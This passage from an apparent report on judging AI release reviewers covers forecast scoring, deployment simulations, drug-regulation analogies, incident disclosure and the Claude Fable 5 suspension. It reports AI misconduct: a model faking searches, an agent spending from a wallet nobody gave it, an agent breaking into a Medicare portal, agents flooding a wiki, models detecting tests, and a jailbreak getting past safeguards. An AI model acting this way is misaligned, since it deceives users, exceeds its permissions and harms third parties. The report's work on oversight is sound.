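| 1 and 2 | 2% | 11% | No | 0.0004 | 0.0121 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 5% | 11% | No | 0.0025 | 0.0121 |
| 6 and 7 | 10% | 11% | No | 0.0100 | 0.0121 |
| 8 | 20% | 11% | No | 0.0400 | 0.0121 |
| 9 | 40% | 11% | Yes | 0.3600 | 0.7921 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.048** | **0.099** |

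Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About one in ten of the models that a well-calibrated reviewer puts at 10% will do the harm. Nine releases are too few to check each probability level separately, but we can compare the sum of a reviewer's forecasts with the number of harms. C's and D's forecasts each add up to 0.99 expected harms, and one harm occurred, so both reviewers look well calibrated overall. But D's forecasts don't help us decide which model to hold. C's Brier score is better because C gave the highest probability to the model that did the harm.

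This ranking depends on a single event. If release 1 had caused the harm instead of release 9, C would have scored 0.132 and D would still have scored 0.099. Nine releases can still expose a large error. If a reviewer forecast 50% every time and those forecasts were right, we would expect four or five harms, and there would be only a 2% chance of seeing one or none.

The Brier score also encourages honesty, at least on average. If a reviewer believes the chance of harm is p but writes q, their expected score is

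p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. So a reviewer who believes 1% but writes 2% to delay a release will have a worse score in the long run. Unfortunately, it will be worse by only 0.0001 per forecast, which won't deter anyone.

The Brier score barely separates better from worse forecasts of rare, serious harms. When such a harm occurs, a reviewer who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second thought the harm ten times less likely. The logarithmic score separates them better. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a reviewer gave to what happened, which is 4.6 for the first reviewer and 6.9 for the second. However, a reviewer who forecasts 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so the organization has to set a minimum forecast.

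No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events, so reviewers should also forecast how often a model will show less serious misbehavior, which is common enough to count.

### Comparing predictions with real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts with behavior after release for several of its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools, and the researchers used these rates as their forecasts. After the release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the real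 rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out. They analyzed three earlier releases in retrospect. In all, they used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors occurred because the simulation didn't match the live system closely enough. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

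In 13 comparable cases where a misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, did so seven times. The standard test may have done worse because models can recognize the usual tests. An automated detector classified 99–100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of both real and simulated conversations.

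Overall, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average logarithmic score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that it came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows in advance which categories those will be, and a forecast of "no change" is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates (on a logarithmic scale) is also weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehavior are much more common than others in every model. An organization should therefore compare its reviewers' forecasts with the figures from the last release. Reviewers who can't predict better than those figures aren't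 useful as forecasters, though they may be useful in other ways.

According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI had tried similar production evaluations in December 2025 and uncovered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

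The main forecasts covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They excluded business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so they provide little evidence about agents that can change things in the outside world. They are also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

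Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, have a way to forecast failures that never appear in testing. Instead of recording only whether a query got a dangerous answer, they estimate the probability that it would get one if someone sent it again and again. Two queries may both have received safe answers in a test even though one is far more likely to fail the next time. If p₁ is this probability for the first query, p₂ for the second and so on, the chance that at least one of n queries gets a dangerous answer is

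1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing therefore produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

Much of the danger usually comes from a few very risky queries, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and calculate the share of queries above each score. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of that share falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

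They tried this on queries asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of these misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the riskiest query, across a range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten. But the average error was about 50-fold, because some forecasts missed by much more. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

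The "deployment" in these experiments was more queries from the same source as the test. Real attackers change their methods when one fails, and customers find uses that nobody tested. More recent work, such as *PosteriorBench* (2026), is on efficient ways to produce realistic examples of a rare behavior, so that reviewers can see what the behavior would look like as well as how often to expect it.

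Both methods forecast what a model will do, and a reviewer still has to judge how much damage would result.

### How drug regulators and security teams count misses

Drug regulators have much longer records than AI companies. In a 2017 study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues took all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and tracked them until February 2017. According to the abstract reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they counted 123 later safety events: 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. Fricker, a reporter for the cancer news site ecancer, writes that the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and that 30.8% of drugs had at least one within ten years.

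So the FDA's rate of misses is about 1% if only withdrawals count and about 31% if any of these events does. Neither figure is the share of drugs the FDA should have rejected, because a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm, and even a withdrawal doesn't prove that the approval was wrong. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases, describes how the leukemia drug Iclusig left the US market in 2013 because of life-threatening blood clots. The drug returned two months later because its benefits outweighed its risks for a narrow group of patients.

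Other studies also show that the rate of safety problems depends on how they are defined. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that of 52 new cancer drugs the FDA approved through its accelerated route from 2011 to 2020, 69% later had some safety action, but only two (3.8%) left the market for safety reasons. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 22 of 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 were withdrawn, 19 of them for safety reasons.

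The count also depends on which regulator is counting. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared safety communications in four countries about the same 185 drugs. The French regulator issued them for 50 of the drugs and the Spanish regulator for 21, though the drugs were no safer in Spain.

Besides counting intrusions, security teams ask who noticed each one first and how long it took. AI companies should ask the same two questions. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the attacks that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%, often to demand a ransom. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 25 days when outsiders reported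 the intrusion and nine when the victims found it themselves, according to a summary on longform.social.

These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet. Espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days, and those involving a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM for an average of 393. Companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time such a company discovers one of these intruders, it can no longer tell how they got in. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to espionage and to North Korean workers who got IT jobs under false pretenses. The rise therefore doesn't show that defenders became worse at finding the same kind of attack.

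### AI incidents: the Medicare breach and other disclosures

AI companies have only begun to keep comparable records. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary reporting system on September 16, 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. A month later, Forlini counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page. Most dated from late spring, and it took OpenAI months to notice them or make them public. In one case, on June 26, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made an unauthorized payment from it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

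The best-documented delay is from the Australian Medicare breach, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, up to 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the Australian agency on September 10, 29 days after that. The agency's staff first saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on September 15.

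Even the date of the breach was unclear at first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave it as July 18, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A month's difference can decide whether an incident falls inside a forecast period. More importantly, anyone settling a forecast at the end of June would have found no sign of the breach and recorded no incident. Organizations should settle forecasts when the period ends and check again, perhaps a year later, for incidents that have since come to light.

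Outsiders sometimes disclose an incident before the company does. In September 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A company should therefore record separately who found an incident, when the company learned of it, and who made it public.

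California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is meant to make such evidence less dependent on goodwill. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to work out how to sort through it. Incident reports would also help settle forecasts, because the reviewer's employer would no longer be the only one deciding what to record. But a company can only report what it has noticed, so a reporting law would not by itself have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach.

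### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a company has released 12 models and none has caused serious harm. If each release had a probability r of causing it, the chance of 12 clean releases would be (1 − r)¹², which falls to 5% when r is about 22%. So by the usual 95% standard, the record is consistent with reviewers missing serious harm in anywhere from zero to about 22% of releases.

| Releases without serious harm | Highest rate of misses that still fits |
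|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 199 | 1.5% |

For longer records without a miss, three divided by the number of releases approximates the highest plausible miss rate. A company would need 199 clean releases to show from outcomes alone that the miss rate is below the 1.5% threshold in the earlier example. That would take more than six years even at OpenAI's pace in the fall of 2026, when it released six models in about ten weeks. One miss in 12 releases is hardly more informative, because it is consistent with any miss rate from 0.2% to 38%. An executive who fires a reviewer after one miss, or promotes one after 12 clean releases, is mostly responding to luck.

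The calculation also assumes that the company would have noticed any serious harm. If the company notices only half of such harms, 12 apparently clean releases are compatible with a true rate of about 44%.

A company that improves its monitoring can record more harmful incidents even when fewer occur. Suppose its models cause 20 incidents in one year and it detects 5 of them. The next year they cause only 10, but with better monitoring it detects 8. OpenAI's list is likely to grow because the company has extended its monitoring to all of its evaluation and reinforcement learning runs.

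In Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing sees the many new risks found after approval as a sign that the FDA takes its responsibility for drug safety seriously. That is fair to the people who monitor drugs, but we can't tell from it how well others reviewed the drugs beforehand. To compare two years fairly, a company can run its new monitoring on the earlier year's logs, if it still has them.

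Differences between companies are even harder to interpret. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse ones. The counts are therefore not a reliable measure of whose agents are more dangerous. If executives treat the number of reported incidents as a measure of failure, the company that looks for incidents least carefully will seem the safest.

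A forecast should state the expected use, because one model may have a hundred times as many users as another. If people use one model 100 million times and it causes four incidents, while they use another 2 million times and it causes one, the second causes 12.5 times as many incidents per use. Suppose a reviewer gives a 5% chance of harm for a release to a million people, and the sales department then offers the model to 20 million. If every additional million people adds the same independent risk, the chance of harm is now 64%, and the reviewer shouldn't lose credit for having written 5%.

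Some kinds of model are also riskier than others. Downing's study found more safety events among biologics (drugs made from living organisms) and psychiatric drugs. An FDA reviewer who handled mainly those would have more misses than an equally skilled colleague. A reviewer who gets all the autonomous agents likewise shouldn't be compared directly with one who gets the translation models. The Brier score adjusts for this only in part. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a worse score on harms with a 30% chance than on harms with a 2% chance, so reviewers should be ranked on their forecasts for the same models.

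**Harms outside the review.** The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have, so the break-in is not a miss by whoever reviewed those models for release. It may well be a failure by whoever let the agent run with access to the live internet, and an organization that wants to learn from it should find out whether anyone reviewed that decision.

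Reviewers could abuse this distinction by naming only a few narrow harms and disclaiming responsibility for the rest. The organization can prevent this by also requiring them to forecast, in each review, whether any serious harm not on their list will occur. If such harms keep occurring, the reviewers are looking for the wrong things, even if they score well on the harms they named.

### What a good record tells us about blocked models

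A forecast about a model's behavior after release can't be scored if the model is blocked. If a company blocks every model given more than a 1.5% chance of causing serious harm, the only forecasts it can score for that kind of harm are those of 1.5% or less. One reviewer might give the blocked models a 3% chance and another might give them 60%. If the two made the same forecasts about the approved models, their scores will be identical, even though the first was recommending caution in a close case and the second was predicting a probable disaster.

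Other people's decisions can also distort the record of approved models. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 models a 4% chance of causing a certain harm, and four of them would cause it. The security team has other evidence and persuades the board to block ten models, including three of the four harmful ones. One of the 90 released models, or 1.1%, then causes the harm. The reviewer's forecasts were perfectly calibrated across all 100 models, but they look almost four times too high when scored only on the released ones. The board should record why it blocked each model and whether it relied on anything the reviewer didn't know.

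Good calibration on approved models is still some reason to trust the same reviewer about a blocked one, and the reason is stronger when the models are similar. The reviewer's record is relevant if the blocked model did slightly worse than the approved ones on tests that have predicted real behavior before. It is very weak evidence if the reviewer blocked the model for a kind of deception that no earlier model had shown. The most useful cases are models the board released despite a forecast of high risk, because those are the only high forecasts that can be checked against what happened.

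Reviewers can also make predictions about a blocked model that can be checked without releasing it. A reviewer who wants to hold a model because it misreports its actions could predict that a second team will see this in at least 2% of its runs. If the team sees it in only 0.1% of runs, the reviewer has overestimated how often the model misbehaves, and the company should reconsider the hold. If the team sees it in 3% of runs, the reviewer was right about the model's behavior, though not necessarily about the harm it would cause.

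## Estimating how often a block was needless

An organization can get some evidence about the harm a blocked release would have done by finding a case where somebody else approved the same thing or something similar. Such comparisons are possible even for rare and dangerous cases, but they seldom give a clear answer. Where the organization can tolerate some harm, it can get a clear answer by letting a small random share of blocked cases go ahead and seeing what happens.

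### Rejected drugs that later won approval

When the FDA refuses a drug, the company can improve its application and try again, so researchers can track whether refused drugs are later approved. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them, or half, at the first review. By June 2013 it had approved another 71, a median of 435 days after the first refusal, for a total of 222 (73.5%).

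The FDA later approved 47% of the drugs it had refused. This doesn't mean that 47% of the refusals were needless, because the company had usually changed something before the approval. It might have run another trial, chosen a lower dose, added a warning to the label or fixed its manufacturing. In 24 of the 151 refusals, the FDA was unsure that the company had found the right dose. Approval of a safer dose is not evidence that the original dose would have been harmless.

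The reasons for refusal are more informative than the overall rate. The counts that Sacks and colleagues give are enough to work out how each group fared:

| Problem at the first review | Drugs refused | Approved by June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Both | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Manufacturing or labeling only | 23 | 19 (83%) |

The refusals most likely to have prevented harm were of 11 drugs whose trials had more deaths among patients taking the new drug than among those taking the alternative. The FDA approved none of the 11 during the study period. This does not prove that the refusals prevented harm, since a small difference in deaths can arise by chance and the agency that first refused the drugs also decided whether to approve them later.

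The FDA wasn't necessarily right to refuse the 80 drugs that never won approval, either. Companies resubmitted only 87 of the 151 refused drugs during the study, and the FDA approved 71 of those (82%). Some of the 64 they didn't resubmit were probably bad drugs. In other cases, another trial may have cost more than the drug would ever earn, and companies whose drugs were refused in 2012 had little time to try again.

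The choice of cases can easily distort such estimates, as more recent figures show. RSM, a consultancy, analyzed about 300 of the FDA's refusal letters and reports that 219 of them (73%) concerned products that the FDA later approved, compared with 47% in the older study. The 73% mostly reflects which letters the FDA chose to publish. The FDA used to publish such letters only after it had approved the drug, and its first large batch, in July 2025, covered only approved drugs, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. An AI company that studies only the blocks it later reversed will get a similarly inflated figure.

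The FDA's complete response letters also specify what a company must do to resolve the agency's objections, and release reviewers should do the same whenever they recommend a hold. If the reviewers later approve the same model unchanged because further tests found nothing, the hold was probably needless, though it may still have been reasonable at the time. If the developer retrained the model first, the approval is weak evidence about the blocked version. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes an expert who calls failures "sources of knowledge", but they are useful as such only if someone records what changed between the refusal and the approval.

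### Countries that decided differently

The comparison is better when another regulator approved the same drug at about the same time. The most famous example is thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Its American licensee applied to the FDA in September 1960, but the reviewer, Frances Oldham Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence, and the FDA never approved the drug for that use. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

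The German figure gives a rough estimate of the harm the refusal prevented. The United States had a little over three times as many people as West Germany, so at the same rate the drug would have harmed about 8,000 American babies. But Germans could buy it for about four years before its maker withdrew it in November 1961, and Americans could have bought it for only about one, which reduces the estimate to about 2,000. The real number could be well above or below that, but it was almost certainly far more than 17.

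Thousands of Americans took thalidomide even though the FDA had not approved it, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* The licensee had given it to doctors to try on their patients. So the 17 cases also don't measure what happens when nobody takes the drug.

Kelsey's foresight is harder to judge from this case. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'* calls it "a stroke of luck" that the application landed on her desk. She first objected to the poor quality of the evidence, and later to the risk of nerve damage in adults. She deserves credit for refusing to approve a drug on weak evidence, but she did not initially predict birth defects.

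**Beta blockers and the drug lag.** Foreign approvals can also show how much harm a refusal did. Beta blockers reduce the risk of death after a heart attack. According to Econlib, they were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumors. Critics estimated that the drugs would save at least 10,000 American lives a year. Accounts give different dates because the FDA had approved one beta blocker, propranolol, by 1968. The dispute was over wider uses and newer drugs.

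The estimate of 10,000 lives is also shaky. The pharmacologist William Wardell made it for the beta blocker practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other beta blockers did save lives after heart attacks, so the delay probably led to a great many deaths. But anyone who counts the lives a blocked product would have saved should also subtract the harm it would have done.

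Beta blockers became the best-known case of the "drug lag", the complaint that Americans got new medicines later than Europeans. A 1985 Cato Institute paper says critics pointed to a fall in the number of innovative new drugs, from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17. That fall doesn't measure how many good drugs the FDA kept out. Until 1962, companies did not have to prove that a drug worked, so some of the missing drugs were probably useless.

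*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a critics' account, argues that needless refusals tend to persist because nobody can identify the victims. It also contains rare direct evidence. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing a new form of insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one critic's recollection, but it suggests a simple check. If the recorded reason for a hold has nothing to do with the probability or size of the harm, an evaluator can tell that something is wrong without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

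A joint study of 107 drug applications from 2014 to 2016 found that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US FDA reached the same decision on more than 90% of them. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA at first refused eight drugs that the EMA approved, but later approved all eight.

The eight refusals were not necessarily needless, because companies often applied in Europe later and with more evidence. Most of the FDA's approvals after a resubmission relied on the same additional data that the EMA had seen during its first review. In those cases the European reviewers were no less cautious than the Americans, but their decision was easier because they had more data.

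The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the agencies often look at the same trials. *FDA first to global follow-on* found that 19 of 28 European approvals of cancer drugs used the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. A misleading trial can mislead both agencies, so their agreement shows that two groups of reviewers read the evidence alike, but not that the drug is safe.

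Counting the drugs that only one agency approved doesn't work either. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found 347 drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA did. Of the 185, 43 were approved in 2023, the last year of the study, and only four in 2016. Many of those 43 had probably just not reached Europe yet. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that European approval of these drugs comes a median of about 12 months after American approval, the reverse of the old drug lag.

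Counting only formal refusals can also understate how often reviewers block something. From December 2015 to the end of 2022, Health Canada considered 272 new drugs and did not approve 15 of them. According to *New drug submissions in Canada*, companies withdrew 14 submissions, usually after the agency had found problems in the data, and only two received a negative ruling. AI developers may likewise shelve a model when they hear informally that the reviewers are unhappy. An organization that wants to know how often its reviewers are too strict should record these withdrawals along with the official holds.

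### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

No other country will release a model that its developer has held back, so the closest substitute for a foreign release is to check whether models already on the market can do the same dangerous things. Anthropic made this comparison in June 2026, after the US government forced it to withdraw a model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards.

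On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, even those inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models stayed available.

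Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive had declined. A senior official quoted by IAPP called the export controls "a last resort". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

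The White House may have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that it acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the order.

Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, Amazon's results gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

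Anthropic was an interested party, since it was losing business every day the order stood. It also chose the models and ran the tests, and the results come from its own account. The officials had an interest too, since they had to justify withdrawing a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. An independent laboratory with Amazon's report could check Anthropic's comparison in days.

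Even if Anthropic's results are entirely correct, they answer only part of the question:

| | Tasks in Amazon's report | Tasks that only Mythos 5 can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | Succeed, according to Anthropic | Fail, by definition |
| Fable 5 with the jailbreak | Succeeds | Disputed |

The danger lies in the bottom right-hand cell. Even if a jailbreak has exposed only abilities that weaker models share, reviewers still need to know whether it also works on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, and officials said that it exposed all of them. Anthropic's account names the models that succeeded on the reported tasks, but gives only a conclusion about the harder ones. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, which summarizes reporting by Axios, an administration official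 argued that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level that Mythos had reached. That is a good reason to worry about Mythos-level abilities, but not about tasks that Haiku 4.5 can do.

A tester could settle this by using the jailbreak to try to make Fable 5 do a range of tasks that no weaker model can do. If Fable 5 failed at all of them after a serious effort, the suspension was probably not needed to guard against the jailbreak. If it succeeded at several, Anthropic's comparison would be irrelevant. If a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, neither test would reveal much about that danger.

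The three days Fable 5 was on the market before the order don't help much either. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, but the typical intrusion in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for 14 days.

Based on public information, Amazon's specific findings look like a poor reason to keep the model off the market for almost three weeks. Suspending it for a day or two is easier to defend, because officials had a warning from a credible company about a model with rare abilities and did not yet know how extensive the jailbreak was. But on the evening of June 12, Anthropic was already saying that other public models could find the same flaws. The government could test that claim quickly, so each further day of suspension needed a better justification.

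The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day, but this does not show that the block was needless. As with a resubmitted drug, the product had changed somewhat since it was blocked. Anthropic had trained a new misuse classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic had also promised to search for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models. The officials may have decided that they had overreacted, that the new classifier had removed the danger, or that the promises were worth having.

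Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reports this, but neither source gives a rate. If programmers sent 10 million harmless requests a day, an increase of a tenth of a percentage point in the share blocked would mean 10,000 more needless blocks every day. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, users are putting up with these extra blocks for very little safety.

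### Letting a small random share through

Some organizations can find out directly how many of their blocks are needless. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, uses software to score each payment for fraud risk and blocks those with high scores. Nobody learns whether a blocked payment was honest, which is the selective labels problem described earlier. Michael Manapat, who worked on machine learning at Stripe, described the company's solution in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. If a cardholder later disputes one of these charges as fraudulent, Stripe knows that the block would have been justified.

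Suppose a company flags 100,000 payments to block but lets a random 1% of them through. Of those 1,000 payments, 930 prove honest and 70 fraudulent. Each payment in the sample represents 100 flagged ones, so about 93,000 of the 100,000 blocks would have been needless. With a sample of this size, the true share of needless blocks is very likely between 91% and 95%.

The company can now calculate all three rates that it could not get from its ordinary files. Say it also approved 1.9 million payments, of which 1,900 turned out to be fraudulent. It then had about 8,900 frauds in 2 million payments, a base rate of 0.4%. The software flagged 7,000 of the 8,900 frauds, a hit rate of 79%. It also flagged 93,000 of about 1.99 million honest payments, a false-alarm rate of just under 5%.

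The software may still be worth using even if 93% of its blocks are needless, as reviewer A was. If each fraud costs $100 and each honest sale earns $5, blocking all 100,000 payments prevents $700,000 in fraud and loses $465,000 in profit.

**Weighting the sample.** The company doesn't have to treat every blocked payment alike. It can let through more of the borderline cases and very few of the riskiest ones, which keeps its losses down. But it must then give each payment in the sample a weight of one divided by its chance of going through:

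| | Borderline payments | High-risk payments |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the software | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of being let through | 2% | 0.5% |
| Let through | 1,600 | 100 |
| Of these, honest | 1,560 | 75 |
| Weight of each payment | 50 | 200 |
| Estimated needless blocks | 78,000 | 15,000 |

The total is again 93,000. Without the weights, the company would see that 1,635 of the 1,700 payments were honest and conclude that 96% of its blocks were needless. That estimate is too high because the sample contains too many borderline payments.

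A computer has to choose the sample, because an employee who picks cases that look safe will overestimate how many blocks were needless. Every kind of blocked case also needs some chance of selection. If the company never lets through blocked payments above $10,000, it can't estimate how many of those blocks were needless. The company has to wait until most disputes have come in, or it will count some frauds as honest sales.

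### False alarms in security operations

Security teams can often check whether an alarm was false without taking this kind of risk. In a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's computers for signs of attack, analysts investigate alarms raised by software. They can look at logs and ask the employee involved, so they eventually get some kind of answer about most alarms.

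Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in such centers and interviewed another 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raised very many false alarms, but their more detailed descriptions showed that most were what the researchers call benign triggers. The software had correctly flagged the behavior it was designed to detect, but the behavior had a legitimate explanation. For instance, an administrator might have run a program that attackers also use. The 99% in the title reflects practitioners' impressions rather than a count of alarms, and the samples were small, so the study is better evidence about the kinds of false alarm than about their number.

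The distinction matters for judging release reviewers because the two kinds of mistake need different remedies. Suppose a reviewer blocks a model for deleting files without permission. If a second team can't reproduce the behavior, the tests were faulty and the organization should improve them. If the model does delete files but customers will only use it on temporary copies, the test was right and the reviewer misjudged the setting. The reviewer then needs to know more about how people will use the model, and more testing of the same kind won't help. If Anthropic's account is correct, Amazon's finding was of this second kind, because the jailbreak was real but its output was harmless.

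The comparison is limited because an analyst investigates something that has already happened. A release reviewer has to judge what thousands of strangers will do later, which no log can show.

### Why nobody should do this with catastrophic risks

A company can afford to lose money on 70 fraudulent payments, but it cannot afford to release a few dangerous AI models at random to check its reviewers' decisions. In this report's first example, the reviewer flagged 26 models, of which 8 (31%) were dangerous. At $2 billion per harmful release, letting one of the flagged models through at random would cost about $615 million on average, while avoiding a hold that costs $30 million. Ten such releases would cost about $6 billion. If three of the ten did serious harm, the true share of dangerous models among those blocked could still be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

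The people who would bear most of the harm also have not agreed to take part. If the company released the model's weights, it could not end the experiment when things went wrong.

Sampling individual requests is more practical, because a classifier may block thousands a day and most would do little damage if allowed. A company could reasonably let through 1% of the debugging requests that its cybersecurity classifier blocks only as a precaution. It should not do the same with requests for help growing a dangerous virus, because one success could do more harm than all the needless blocks combined, and the company might not learn of it for years.

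For these cases, organizations have to use weaker substitutes.

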